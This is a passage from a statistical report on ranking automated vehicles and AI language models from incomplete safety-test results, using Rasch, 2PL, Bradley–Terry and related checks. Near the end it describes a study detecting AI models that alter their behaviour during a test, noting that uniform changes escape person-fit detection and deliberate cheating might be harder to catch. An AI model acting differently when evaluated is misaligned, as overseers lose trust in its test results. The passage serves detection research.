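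where k is a single noise level for the whole data set. A k of 1 gives the same variance as pass/fail results, and a lower k means that each run reveals more about the system. The variance shrinks near 0 and 1, as it should when nearly all runs turn out alike. The model assumes a bell-shaped spread of scores, however, which would fit braking results poorly if most runs ended either in a complete stop or in no braking at all.

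Balkır and colleagues also excluded items on which weaker models tended to score higher than stronger ones. This is reasonable when the aim is to reproduce an overall ranking with less testing. In a safety test, however, the evaluator should first investigate the scenarios in which the supposedly best systems do worst.

### Paired comparisons

Sometimes testers can't recreate a scenario at another site, but they can run two systems one after the other under the same conditions. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, ranks systems from such paired tests:

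P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

This is the Rasch formula with a rival system in place of the scenario, and the two models are closely connected. Suppose A and B each run the same scenario once and exactly one of them passes. Under the Rasch model, the odds that A passed are exp(θ_A − θ_B), because the scenario's difficulty affects both systems equally and cancels out. Testers therefore don't need to know how hard the scenario was. The Plackett–Luce model from the previous section extends this idea to groups of more than two systems.

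*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven robot policies, which are programs that control a robot arm, with paired tests. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and surroundings. For each comparison, a server assigned two policies at random without naming them. The evaluator ran both from nearly the same starting position and recorded which one did better. The 1,224 runs produced 612 comparisons.

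To check the resulting ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, bringing the total to 4,284 runs. Because the table of results was now complete, they could rank the policies by average progress and use that ranking as the reference. The rankings from paired comparisons matched it better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 standard tasks and 44 runs per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. This check favoured the paired method somewhat, because the reference ranking came from the same tasks as the paired comparisons, while the conventional evaluation used different ones.

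A modified version of the Bradley–Terry model did better still. The standard model treats all comparisons alike, even though a task that is very easy or very hard for both policies gives little evidence of which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore sorted the comparisons into hidden groups of tasks, each with its own difficulty, and allowed each policy to be better or worse at particular groups. Within a group, the model multiplies the chance that one policy succeeds by the chance that the other fails, both taken from Rasch-type curves. The program estimates the groups from the preferences alone, so it needs no description of the tasks.

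For safety rankings, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as a win. The evaluators often gave two robot policies the same progress score but preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. In a car, those qualities could make a system more dangerous. A paired safety test would need a criterion set in advance, such as the lower impact speed or the larger distance from the pedestrian. The ranking would also show only which systems are better than others, not whether any of them is safe.

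## How the two rankings compare in experiments

An evaluator with an incomplete table of test results can rank systems by a latent-trait model or by average pass rate, and the two rankings may disagree. Nobody knows the true order of real driving systems, so neither ranking can be checked against it. Researchers can instead simulate systems and set their true order, but then they also decide how those systems succeed and fail. Studies of real results avoid that problem, but they can only show how far the rankings agree with each other or with an outside measure.

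### A simulation with a known true order

Kang made the most direct comparison for driving. He invented ten automated vehicles and six driving environments, from a sunny suburb to a snowy intersection. He assigned each vehicle a latent safety score and each environment a difficulty and a discrimination, then used the 2PL formula to calculate each vehicle's chance of passing in each environment. He left out 40% of the vehicle-environment pairs and generated 1,000 trials for each of the rest. He then ranked the vehicles by average pass rate and by a 2PL model fitted to the same results.

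He chose specific environments for two of the vehicles and random ones for the other eight. The "True Safe AV", the safest of the ten, ran only in the hardest environments (three according to the experiment description, four according to the appendix). The mediocre "Fake Safe AV" ran only in the three easiest. By the 2PL formula, it would pass about 30% of trials across all six environments, but it passes 57% across the three it ran.

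Kang measured accuracy with Spearman's rank correlation:

1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's true and estimated rank. The result is 1 if the two orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. He ran three other simulations in the same way. The table gives the mean correlation with the true order over 20 runs, and the difficulty gap is the distance between the easiest and hardest scenario.

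| Simulation | Systems | Coverage | Difficulty gap | Average pass rate | 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 12 | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drugs tested in hospitals | 10 | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Automated vehicles | 10 | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 8 | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

With ten vehicles, a correlation of 0.916 corresponds to one vehicle moving three places, three others each moving one place to make room, and another two neighbours swapping. That swap moved the safest vehicle from first to second. On its own, it would have lowered the correlation only to 0.988, the same as a swap between ninth and tenth, so a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that the right system comes first. Among the security products, the average put the third-best first and the second-best fifth.

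### Random gaps and biased gaps

To find out when averages fail, Kang varied the share of empty cells from 0% to 70% and the difficulty gap from 0.5 to 5 units, which gave 150 combinations. For each combination, he generated 15 data sets with cells missing at random and 15 with difficulty-biased missingness, where some systems run mostly easy scenarios and others mostly hard ones. Each data set had ten systems, ten scenarios and 100 trials per filled cell.

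| Correlation of average pass rates with the true order | Random gaps | Difficulty-biased gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all 150 combinations | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Mean where at least 40% of cells were empty | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Worst combination | 0.77 | 0.24 |

The 2PL stayed at or above 0.993 throughout. The figure of 0.24 comes from the most extreme combination, in which 70% of cells were empty and the easiest and hardest scenarios differed by 5 units of difficulty. At a discrimination of 1, a system with a 50% chance of passing the hardest scenario would pass the easiest one 99.3% of the time. Average pass rates did far better over the whole grid, although biased gaps roughly doubled their error.

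### How far the simulations favour the 2PL

The 2PL generated the data, so a single number determined how safe each vehicle was. No two vehicles could differ as Systems P and Q did, with one better at cut-ins and the other at noticing pedestrians. With so many trials, it is unsurprising that fitting the same formula recovered the order.

The same assumption also favors the average pass rate when the table is complete. Under the 2PL, a system with a higher score is more likely to pass each scenario, so its expected average is also higher, whatever the difficulties. The perfect result for language models at full coverage therefore follows from the assumption, and it doesn't show that the average works for complete tables in which systems have different strengths.

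Kang anticipates this criticism. He calls the design a correctly specified simulation, not a tautology, and points out that both methods received the same data and that the true order is known only when the data are invented. He acknowledges that the design deliberately favours methods that can model difficulty. He does not claim that real systems follow the 2PL, and he says that validation will need real pass/fail results from individual trials.

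These replies defend his finding about averages better than his finding about the 2PL. Averages will mislead wherever some scenarios are harder and some systems skip them, whether or not the 2PL's assumptions hold, but the 2PL's near-perfect results depend on those assumptions. Kang cites a textbook for the claim that such models tolerate moderate violations, but none of his simulations violate the assumptions.

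The vehicle simulation also used many trials, 36,000 in all, whereas the Chinese motorway test of 36 cars reported 183. If a vehicle with a score of 0 ran in the four environments of middling difficulty, the standard error of its score would be about 0.015 with 1,000 trials per environment, 0.10 with 20 and 0.46 with one, even if the evaluator knew the environments' difficulties and discriminations exactly. In the drug simulation, the ten true scores spanned 3.5 units, or about 0.4 between neighbours. Vehicles that close together would often change places if each ran only once per environment. The lead of 1.000 over 0.916 may therefore not carry over to a small test, although chance affects averages too, so few trials would not necessarily favour them.

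Among the security products, the correlation for averages was the same in all 20 runs, which suggests that Kang redrew the trial outcomes each time but kept the same cells empty. If so, the runs reliably show what happens with one pattern of gaps, but not how often such patterns give misleading results.

Kang also compared the 2PL only with the plain average, not with additive adjustment or the Rasch model, so his experiments can't show how much of the improvement requires the 2PL.

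He probably printed the true discriminations in place of his estimates. He reports estimated discriminations of 3.69 for dense city traffic at night and 1.56 for the sunny suburb, and suggests that regulators can use such figures to decide which test conditions to require. Both figures match the true values in his appendix to two decimal places. So do the two discriminations he reports for language tasks, although his estimates of those tasks' difficulties differ from the true values by 0.4 and 0.6. Estimates from random trials would hardly ever match so exactly.

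### The "scaling law" and the 95% rule

Kang's main result, which he calls the "Evaluation Failure Scaling Law", is that the ranking error of averages grows with S × D, the share of empty cells multiplied by the difficulty gap. The simplest version makes the error proportional to a power of this product, but it explains only 59% of the variation across the grid (R² = 0.587). A regression with separate terms for S, D and their product explains 78%, but it predicts a correlation of about 0.59 for the most extreme combination, where the simulations gave 0.24. Kang accepts that he hasn't established a precise formula. He still calls the result a law, but prefers to describe it as a "failure surface".

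He advises using the average if coverage is above 95% and the difficulty gap is small, and item response theory otherwise. The rule does not depend on whether the pattern of empty cells is biased, even though he finds that biased patterns cause the severe errors. His results also give no particular reason to set the threshold at 95%. At 80% coverage and the difficulty gap of the vehicle simulation, his regressions predict a correlation for averages of about 0.98 when the pattern is biased and 0.99 when it is random.

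Average pass rates can still mislead when a table is above the threshold. Suppose ten equally safe systems would each pass 95% of runs in six scenarios and 85% in four harder ones. Nine are tested on all ten scenarios and average 91%. The tenth is tested only on the six easier ones, so it averages 95% and ranks first. Coverage is 96%, and the difficulty gap is 1.2 units, smaller than in any of Kang's four main simulations. Kang sets no limit for a "small" gap, so an evaluator could reasonably follow the rule and publish the average. Checking which scenarios each system skipped would reveal the problem.

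The rule also recommends item response theory for a complete table with a large difficulty gap, although averages stayed above 0.95 at full coverage in his simulations, however large the gap was. His advice to publish both rankings is more useful, because readers can see which systems change rank after the adjustment. His code is public, and the whole grid runs in about three minutes on a laptop. An evaluator could adapt the code to use the gaps and trial numbers of a real table, and could add systems with different strengths.

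### Real safety tests of AI models

Spagliardi and colleagues compared the two kinds of ranking on real safety data. Their six sets of tests range from direct requests for harmful help to multiple-choice questions. Between 29 and 82 language models answered each set, giving about 950,000 responses in all. Where an AI judge graded the answers, only the highest grade counted as safe.

Their two rankings agree closely, with correlations from 0.97 to 1.00, which is unsurprising because every model answered every item in a set. Their experiment with random items is more informative about incomplete tests. They set aside ten models, fitted the 2PL to the others, and drew a limited number of items at random. They ranked the ten models on those items, once by share of safe responses and once by latent safety score, and compared each ranking with the models' order by share of safe responses on the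 full set. They repeated this for 70 to 100 different selections of models. The table shows some of the average correlations.

| Test set | Items drawn | Share of safe responses | Latent safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 38 of 5,694 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 260 of 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
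| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

In the twelve reported comparisons, the latent score never beat the average pass rate by more than 0.01 and trailed it by up to 0.06. The comparison somewhat favours the average pass rate, because the reference ranking is itself based on average pass rates. Still, the result fits Kang's finding that tests missing at random do limited damage. Random selection seldom gives one model a much easier test than another, so the latent score has little to correct.

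*GIM* (2026) tests AI models on tasks that combine several mental skills. Some results are missing, for example because models that can't process images skip the image tasks or because a run is incomplete. Even so, the latent scores correlated at about 0.986 with the plain averages. The paper therefore defends the latent score for other properties, such as comparability between models that took different parts of the test, rather than for changing the ranking.

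The paper also reports that models that reason for longer run out of time more often, and that scoring those attempts as zero can rank a model below a version of itself that reasons less. This may be unfair in a test of reasoning ability. But a car that takes too long to decide to brake has failed, so safety evaluators should count a timeout as a failure rather than as missing data.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found larger differences between the two rankings. When latent scores replaced accuracy, 23% of models moved more than ten places on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31% did on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Two models, for example, both answered 83.3% of questions correctly but had latent scores of 1.2 and 0.6 because they succeeded on different questions. The paper takes this as evidence that accuracy alone is insufficient. But if many models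 have nearly the same accuracy, a tiny change in score can move one of them ten places, and a disagreement between two rankings doesn't show which is right.

### Separating the safest systems

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that latent scores give a finer ranking of the safest models, such as the 67 of 77 that scored above 95% on the Anthropic Red Team set. These models' latent scores span nearly five units, but most of that spread comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Converting 95.7% and 99.9% directly into log-odds, without fitting any model, already puts them 3.8 units apart.

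The claim of finer resolution is weaker for models that are close together. If two models were equally safe and gave 15 unsafe responses between them, chance alone would produce a split of five and ten, or a more uneven one, about 30% of the time. A split of five and ten puts the models about 0.7 units apart in log-odds, which looks substantial when the whole group spans five units. Stretching the scale enlarges chance differences as well as real ones. Spagliardi and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of a score, but they base their claim only on the spread of the scores.

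The 2PL does use information that a count of unsafe responses leaves out. The 67 models above 95% on this set each have between 0 and 49 unsafe responses, and because there are only 50 possible counts, some models must tie. The 2PL can separate tied models by which prompts they failed, because it weights prompts by discrimination. However, when most models respond safely to nearly every prompt, a few failures can determine those weights. The scores of the safest models also depend on the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives a score above 6 a probability of about one in a billion.

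### A real table with most cells empty

The gaps in published AI scores are far from random. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores, which cover 19% of the model-benchmark pairs. They used the 2PL formula, but applied it to each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions. They chose the parameter values that minimise the squared errors, with a mild penalty on large values, and dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

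They had no true order to compare with, so they used an outside measure, the time horizons published by METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line relating latent scores to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models with both figures, then tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). The same test on each single benchmark with enough data gave a median R² of 0.62. Six single benchmarks did better than the latent scores, but each covered at most 13 of the models.

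This is a stronger check than agreement with averages of the same data, but newer models usually have both higher latent scores and longer time horizons. A method could get a high correlation by separating old models from new ones, even if it often misordered models released at the same time. Ho and colleagues also compared their scale only with single benchmarks, not with an average or an additive adjustment, so the study doesn't show how much better the latent scores are than simpler ways of combining the results.

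The exact shape of the curve seems to matter little. When Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was almost the same, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864. Both versions had a typical error of about ten percentage points, partly because models have different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

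The results also depend on how the benchmarks are divided. If a benchmark is split into two similar halves, each with its own column, it counts twice even though no model has answered a new question. In driving tests, the equivalent would be splitting "motorway cut-in" into cut-ins from the left and from the right. An average that weights scenarios equally has the same problem. Fitting a latent-trait model to individual trials largely avoids it, because 20 trials carry about the same weight in the likelihood whether they are in one column or divided between two. The extra weight returns if testers run 20 trials in each new column.

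Selective publication is harder to deal with. Ho and colleagues fitted the scale separately to benchmarks that leading developers report and those they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is small compared with the best models' yearly improvement of 0.55 units. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 20 benchmarks the test could easily have missed a real effect.

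*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried to correct public AI results for selective reporting. It used a Heckman model, which estimates a score together with the chance that somebody reports it. The method needs a factor that affects reporting but not performance, and the public tables contained none. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation between reporting and performance reached the limit of its possible range, a sign that the method had broken down. Other estimates had opposite signs, such as 0.87 for a pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. The paper presents these figures as a warning, not as estimates. In driving tests, a track closure for repairs might provide such a factor, because it prevents some tests for reasons unrelated to how the cars would have performed.

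The research group Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated index based on the Rosetta Stone method. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version that gives a 90% interval for each model's score. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. This requirement is sensible for measuring capability, since a model's exact position is hard to estimate from results near 0% or 100%. In safety tests, however, it would exclude many of the best systems. Only System B could qualify in the first invented table, and a car that passed nearly every test never would.

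### Driving systems

Nobody appears to have published a latent-trait ranking of real driving systems from several developers. The nearest study, *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), rated six motion planners and a human driver, who was represented by the path recorded from the actual drive. A motion planner is the part of an automated driving system that chooses the vehicle's path. The planners were research software and simple baselines, not products on the road.

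The method adapts the Elo ratings used in chess, treating each driving scene as an opponent. A planner that does better in a scene than the two ratings predict gains points, and the scene loses points. The formula for the predicted result has the same shape as the Rasch curve, scaled so that each extra 400 points multiplies the planner's odds of success by ten. Results in each scene ranged from 0 to 1 and depended on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, making progress, keeping a safe time to collision and driving comfortably.

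All seven drivers were scored on 12,147 scenes, and the ratings ranked them in the same order as their average scores did. The ratings also placed the scenes on the same scale. The best planner had 2,040 points and the hardest scene had 2,273, so the planner's expected score on that scene was only 21%. When Sun and colleagues grouped the scenes by difficulty, the predicted scores differed from the observed ones by about five percentage points on average.

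Because the table was complete, the study doesn't show which method ranks planners more accurately when results are missing. Sun and colleagues tracked the ratings as results arrived, and the ratings agreed more closely with the average scores as more came in, but the results arrived in random order. Researchers could run a harder test on the same data by deleting some planners' results in the hardest scenes and others' in the easiest, then checking whether the latent-trait model, an adjusted average or the plain average comes closest to the ranking from the full table.

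## Testing whether one safety scale fits the results

A latent-trait model gives every system a single score, even if no single scale describes the systems well. When none does, the ranking may depend more on which scenarios were chosen than on how safe the systems are. Evaluators can check for this in the results table they already have.

### What a single score assumes

Unidimensionality is the assumption that one trait drives all outcomes. It failed for Systems P and Q because each was better in a different kind of scenario. It would also fail if a camera-only system did better than a lidar system in clear weather but worse in fog.

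Local independence means that once we know a system's score and a scenario's difficulty, other outcomes don't help predict a run's result. Suppose mud on a sensor causes a car to fail the pedestrian, cyclist and cut-in runs during a morning of track tests. The model treats these failures as three separate pieces of evidence, even though they share one cause. A simulator can cause a worse violation if it replays a deterministic system 20 times from the same starting point, because the 20 identical outcomes contain no more information than one.

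The models also assume that a scenario is equally hard for any two systems with the same score. Suppose testers use a foam pedestrian that reflects radar poorly. A car that relies on radar will then be more likely to fail the scenario than a car with the same score that relies on cameras.

*Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the method, points out that a second trait can also violate local independence. In the fog example, a lidar system that passes one fog scenario more often than predicted will probably do the same in the next.

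### Two systems that swap places at night

Suppose System M passes 95% of runs in every daytime scenario and 60% in every night scenario. System N passes 85% by day and 75% at night. If both run every scenario equally often, a Rasch model ranks them by average pass rate.

| Scenarios run | M | N | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by day, 1 at night | 86.3% | 82.5% | M |
| 2 by day, 2 at night | 77.5% | 80.0% | N |
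| 1 by day, 3 at night | 68.8% | 77.5% | N |

M ranks first whenever more than 60% of the scenarios take place during the day. The order depends on the list of scenarios, not on chance, so running more trials would not settle it.

When fitted to one daytime and one night scenario, the model also wrongly predicts that N will do better than M by day, with pass rates of 91% and 89%. N actually fails three times as often as M in daylight. The 2PL can't represent a ranking that reverses between day and night either. If M had run only daytime scenarios, both models would probably overestimate how well it drives at night.

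### Predicting hidden results

The most useful check is to hide some of the filled cells, fit the model to the rest, predict the hidden results, and repeat this with other cells. The evaluator should also predict the same hidden results with simpler methods, such as the scenario's average pass rate among the other systems, or additive adjustment. The single scale has failed if its predictions are no better than these, or if a model with separate scores for different kinds of scenario predicts clearly better.

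Log loss, a common measure of accuracy, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% for everything scores 0.69.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied this check to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that AI models should refuse. They had results for 81 models on 398 requests and hid a fifth of them at a time. They compared using one score per model with using three separate scores, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

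| Type of model | Scores per AI model | Log loss on hidden results |
|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| Rasch | 3 | 0.263 |
| 2PL | 3 | 0.258 |

The AI models passed 67% of the time, and a constant forecast of 67% would have scored about 0.63. The Rasch version with one score per model therefore predicts much better than a constant forecast. Using three scores improves the predictions further, raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 72% to 77%.

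The 2PL rows make the improvement look larger than it probably is. The Rasch model is a special case of the one-score 2PL, yet the 2PL fitted even the visible results worse, so the fitting program probably failed to find good parameter values. Copyright requests also explain much of the need for extra scores. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. Without those requests, splitting the remaining score in two lowered the loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, although it did so in all five repeats.

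For a driving table, the evaluator should hide cells in the same pattern as the real gaps. If some systems have no night results, the evaluator should take a system that has them, hide them all, and check how well the model predicts them from that system's daytime results. Hiding random cells is an easier test because the model can still use some of the system's night results.

### Comparing observed and predicted pass rates

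The next check compares each scenario's predicted and observed pass rates separately for high-scoring and low-scoring systems. The overall pass rate can't show whether the model fits, because fitting a Rasch model without priors makes the predicted and observed totals match. Suppose the model predicts that high scorers will pass a night scenario 90% of the time and low scorers 60%, but two equal-sized groups both pass 75% of the time. The total matches, but the scenario doesn't separate the systems as predicted, so somebody should inspect it.

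The evaluator can also check local independence by subtracting the predicted pass rate from the observed one in every cell, then correlating the differences for each pair of scenarios. This correlation is a common statistic called Yen's Q3. *Gaining Insights into Group-Level Course Difficulty via Differential Course Functioning* (2024), a study of university grades, flags a pair of courses if its Q3 differs from the average Q3 of all pairs by more than 0.2. In *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), more pairs of courses failed this kind of check when simulated grades depended on two traits instead of one.

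Several suspicious pairs among the night scenarios would suggest a separate night-driving trait. A single suspicious pair is weaker evidence, and *Item Response Theory* warns that the problem may be in another part of the model. The threshold of 0.2 is also far too low for a small driving comparison. With ten systems, two unrelated sets of leftovers would have a correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2 more than half the time.

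### Refitting on part of the table

If one scale fits, different sets of scenarios should give roughly the same ranking. The evaluator can repeatedly split the scenarios into random halves and rank the systems on each half, which shows how far ranks move by chance. The evaluator then splits the scenarios by type, such as day and night, and ranks the systems on each type. One scale does not fit if ranks move much more between types than between random halves, as they would for M and N.

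Splitting the systems tests whether the scenarios keep the same difficulties. Truong and Koyejo describe a test by the Danish statistician Erling Andersen that estimates the difficulties separately for high-scoring and low-scoring systems. The test statistic is

2 × (sum of the groups' log-likelihoods − log-likelihood of the joint fit)

With two groups and 30 scenarios, a value above about 43 would occur 5% of the time if the Rasch model held. This cutoff assumes many systems, so it is only a rough guide for a dozen.

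A 2PL can be unstable. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) randomly split a large group of AI models into two halves and fitted a 2PL to each. The 25 HarmBench questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept, on average, only 38% of it in the other. Adding priors raised this to 76%. An evaluator who sees ranks change under the 2PL should therefore refit with tighter priors, or with the Rasch model, before concluding that there is a second trait.

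Some real tests pass such checks, and others fail. In *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017), a two-trait model fitted students' answers to an astronomy test no better overall than a one-trait model. *Joint Assessment of the Differential Item Functioning and Latent Trait Dimensionality* (Gnaldi, Bartolucci and Bacci, 2012) examined two national tests for Italian middle schools. A single trait described the mathematics test reasonably well, but there was strong evidence against a single trait for the Italian language test.

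### Scenarios that favour one type of system

Differential item functioning occurs when a scenario is harder for one group of systems than for another group with the same scores. A difference in the groups' average safety does not count, because the test compares only systems with similar scores.

Suppose an evaluator divides lidar and camera systems into two score bands and looks at one fog scenario.

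| Score band | Lidar systems | Camera systems |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18/20 | 12/20 |
| Low | 12/20 | 6/20 |

The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio. In each band, it multiplies one group's passes by the other group's failures and divides by the number of runs:

(18 × 8/40 + 12 × 14/40) ÷ (2 × 12/40 + 8 × 6/40) = 4.3

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Here, the odds of passing are 4.3 times as high for lidar systems as for camera systems with similar scores. But if all the runs come from three or four cars, the evidence is weaker than 80 independent runs would provide, because each car's peculiarities affect all of its runs.

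Stewart and colleagues used this method to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. When they matched models by overall HarmBench score, 13 of the 398 requests favoured one developer's models. They set the threshold so that chance alone would produce one or more such results only 5% of the time. When they matched by separate scores for the three kinds of request, only one request still favoured one developer's models. The single score had probably mixed different behaviours, but the researchers caution that the separate scores may also have hidden real differences between the developers. They found no such requests when they compared models available only through their developers with openly downloadable ones, although the first group's average pass rate was 78% and the second's was 51%.

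How testers should handle a flagged scenario depends on why it was flagged. If the foam pedestrian is nearly invisible to radar but real pedestrians are not, testers should replace the dummy. If the cause is fog, the scenario reveals a real weakness and they should keep it.

### Systems with an odd pattern of passes

The last check covers one system at a time. Suppose a system runs four scenarios once each and its score implies pass probabilities of 95%, 80%, 20% and 5%. It has a 58% chance of passing only the two easy scenarios and a 0.01% chance of passing only the two hard ones. A Rasch model gives both patterns the same score because each contains two passes.

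Person-fit statistics, named for their use in tests of people, measure how unlikely a pattern of results is for a given score. One of them, l_z, takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the value expected at that score and divides by the standard deviation. It is 0.7 for the first pattern and −6.5 for the second. A strongly negative value may mean that somebody recorded results in the wrong column, that the software changed between runs, or that the developer tuned the system to a few well-known hard scenarios.

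Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether person fit can detect AI models that change their behaviour during a test. They used hidden instructions to make models extremely cautious. Person fit detected most cases where models became cautious on only some requests, but missed most cases where they became cautious on every request, because a consistently cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher score. Comparing the new score with an earlier one detected most of these cases. The researchers instructed the models to change their behaviour but did not train them to avoid detection, so deliberate cheating might be harder to detect.

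A car that detects test tracks and drives more carefully in every scenario there would likewise produce an ordinary pattern of results. False alarms are also common. The threshold in this study flagged 10% of the unaltered models. At that rate, a comparison of a dozen cars would falsely flag about one.

### What AI safety tests measure

The same study is the largest attempt to find out how many traits AI safety tests measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave 192 language models eight sets of tests with 5,255 questions in total. They estimated a separate score for each model on each set, then used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of traits that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. This part of the study used the 134 models with complete results.

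One trait explained 47% of the variation in the scores, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers called the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. These percentages describe differences between models' scores on whole tests, not the share of individual answers that the traits predict.

The clearest evidence against a single scale came from an over-refusal test, which gives models credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests correlated at 0.89 with each other but at about −0.7 with scores on the over-refusal test. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on the first two tests and zero on the third. Because of these negative correlations, averaging the three scores partly cancels out the differences between models that each test measures.

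Driving tests can contain the same conflict between reacting to real hazards and not overreacting to harmless situations. If every scenario contains a real hazard, one scale may fit the results very well and still rank the most overcautious car first. None of the checks above would reveal this, because the table has no scenarios in which a car should keep going.

The number of traits is less certain than the finding that there is more than one. Some of the researchers' criteria favoured three traits and others two, and the researchers say they can't cleanly decide between them. The contextual-harm trait also depends on the only two tests they scored by searching for fixed phrases, so it may partly reflect the scoring method. Similarly, if all the night results in a driving study came from one test track, an apparent night-driving trait could be due to the track.

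### Mapping systems and scenarios

Analysts don't have to name the traits in advance. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, placed 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions on a shared two-dimensional map. The questions test reasoning and knowledge, not safety. Their formula extends the Rasch model:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's score − question's difficulty − distance on the map

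Two models with the same score can therefore do well on different questions.

On the map, questions with the same correct answer, such as "yes", often lay close together. In one set of logic puzzles, a model correctly answered all 122 questions whose answer was "yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "no". It may have answered "yes" every time, so its 49% pass rate is weak evidence of how well it reasons. Similarly, a car that always brakes might pass half of a balanced set of scenarios without recognising any hazards.

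Such habits can greatly affect a ranking. Two models differed by only 14 correct answers overall, but on 2,158 questions one was right and the other wrong. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of answer type from the scores, one model fell from 396th place to 814th and the other rose from 344th to 97th.

The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. In a separate experiment with 17 models, removing a similar effect reduced the ranking's correlation with one based on a different way of scoring the answers, from 0.98 to 0.88. The evaluator still has to decide which habits should count, and a tendency to brake too often probably should count in a safety ranking.

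### When a rough scale is good enough

Defenders of a single scale can reply that no real data fit perfectly, and that a rough scale still ranks systems well if those strong in one area tend to be strong in others. This is often true. The table shows how well the average of two traits represents either one, assuming both are equally variable and have bell-shaped distributions.

| Correlation between the traits | Correlation of the average with each trait | Pairs of systems that the average puts in the wrong order for a given trait |
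|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.45 | 0.85 | 18% |
| −0.7 | 0.39 | 37% |

The first two rows resemble HarmBench, where Stewart and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.785 between direct and contextual requests and 0.45 between direct and copyright requests. The last row resembles the relationship between refusal and over-refusal. An average summarizes the first case reasonably well but the last case poorly.

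A high correlation between scenario results is weakest as evidence for a single safety scale among the top systems. The correlation may arise because good systems beat bad ones in every scenario, even though the best few have different strengths. Buyers and regulators usually want to compare those few.

A high correlation also doesn't show that a general safety trait exists. *Validity*, a Stanford University textbook chapter, explains that two related abilities can produce exactly the same data as one general ability with some specialised ones. The evaluator can still use the average as a summary, but it may not predict results in a new kind of scenario.

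### Too few systems for several traits

Kang suggests that evaluators can switch to a model with several traits when one trait is not enough. But his simulations had only 8 to 12 systems, and tables of that size rarely contain enough information to support the switch. With 12 systems and 30 scenarios, a 2PL with three unnamed traits has about 216 values to estimate, and at 60% coverage the table has only 216 filled cells.

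Even the correlation between two known traits would be very uncertain. If the measured correlation between day and night scores were 0.8 across 12 systems, the 95% interval would run from about 0.42 to 0.94, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether a single scale would be adequate.

It helps to choose the categories in advance from engineering knowledge. In the HarmBench study, a 2PL model with three predefined categories predicted hidden results better than one that inferred three traits from the data (log loss 0.258 against 0.284), and it had fewer than half as many values to estimate. For a dozen driving systems, plain pass rates by category will often be an even safer choice.

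### What to publish when one scale fails

The evaluator can report a separate score for each category, such as 95% by day and 60% at night for M, and 85% and 75% for N. A buyer who never drives at night could then choose M, while most others might prefer N. If the scenarios within a category differ in difficulty and some results are missing, the evaluator can fit a separate Rasch model to each category, as long as enough systems share scenarios within it. Anyone who needs a single number can weight the category scores by exposure and severity.

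A minimum standard in each category suits approval decisions better, because excellent daytime driving then can't make up for hitting pedestrians at night. If the minimum were 70%, N would qualify and M would not. The evaluator could then rank only the systems that qualify. The minimum needs its own justification, such as a tolerable rate of harm, and enough trials. With 20 runs in each category, a system with a true pass rate of 65% in one category would reach 70% there by luck 42% of the time. Adding categories also makes the standard stricter. A system with a true pass rate of 75% in each of five categories would meet all five minimums only 30% of the time.

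The evaluator can also report only the comparisons that hold in every category, instead of publishing an overall ranking. Suppose a third system, R, passes 90% of runs by day and 55% at night. M is better than R in both conditions, so M ranks above R whatever the mix of scenarios. N is worse than both by day and better than both at night, so its rank depends on how much weight night driving gets.

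## What happened when public bodies tried latent-trait ratings

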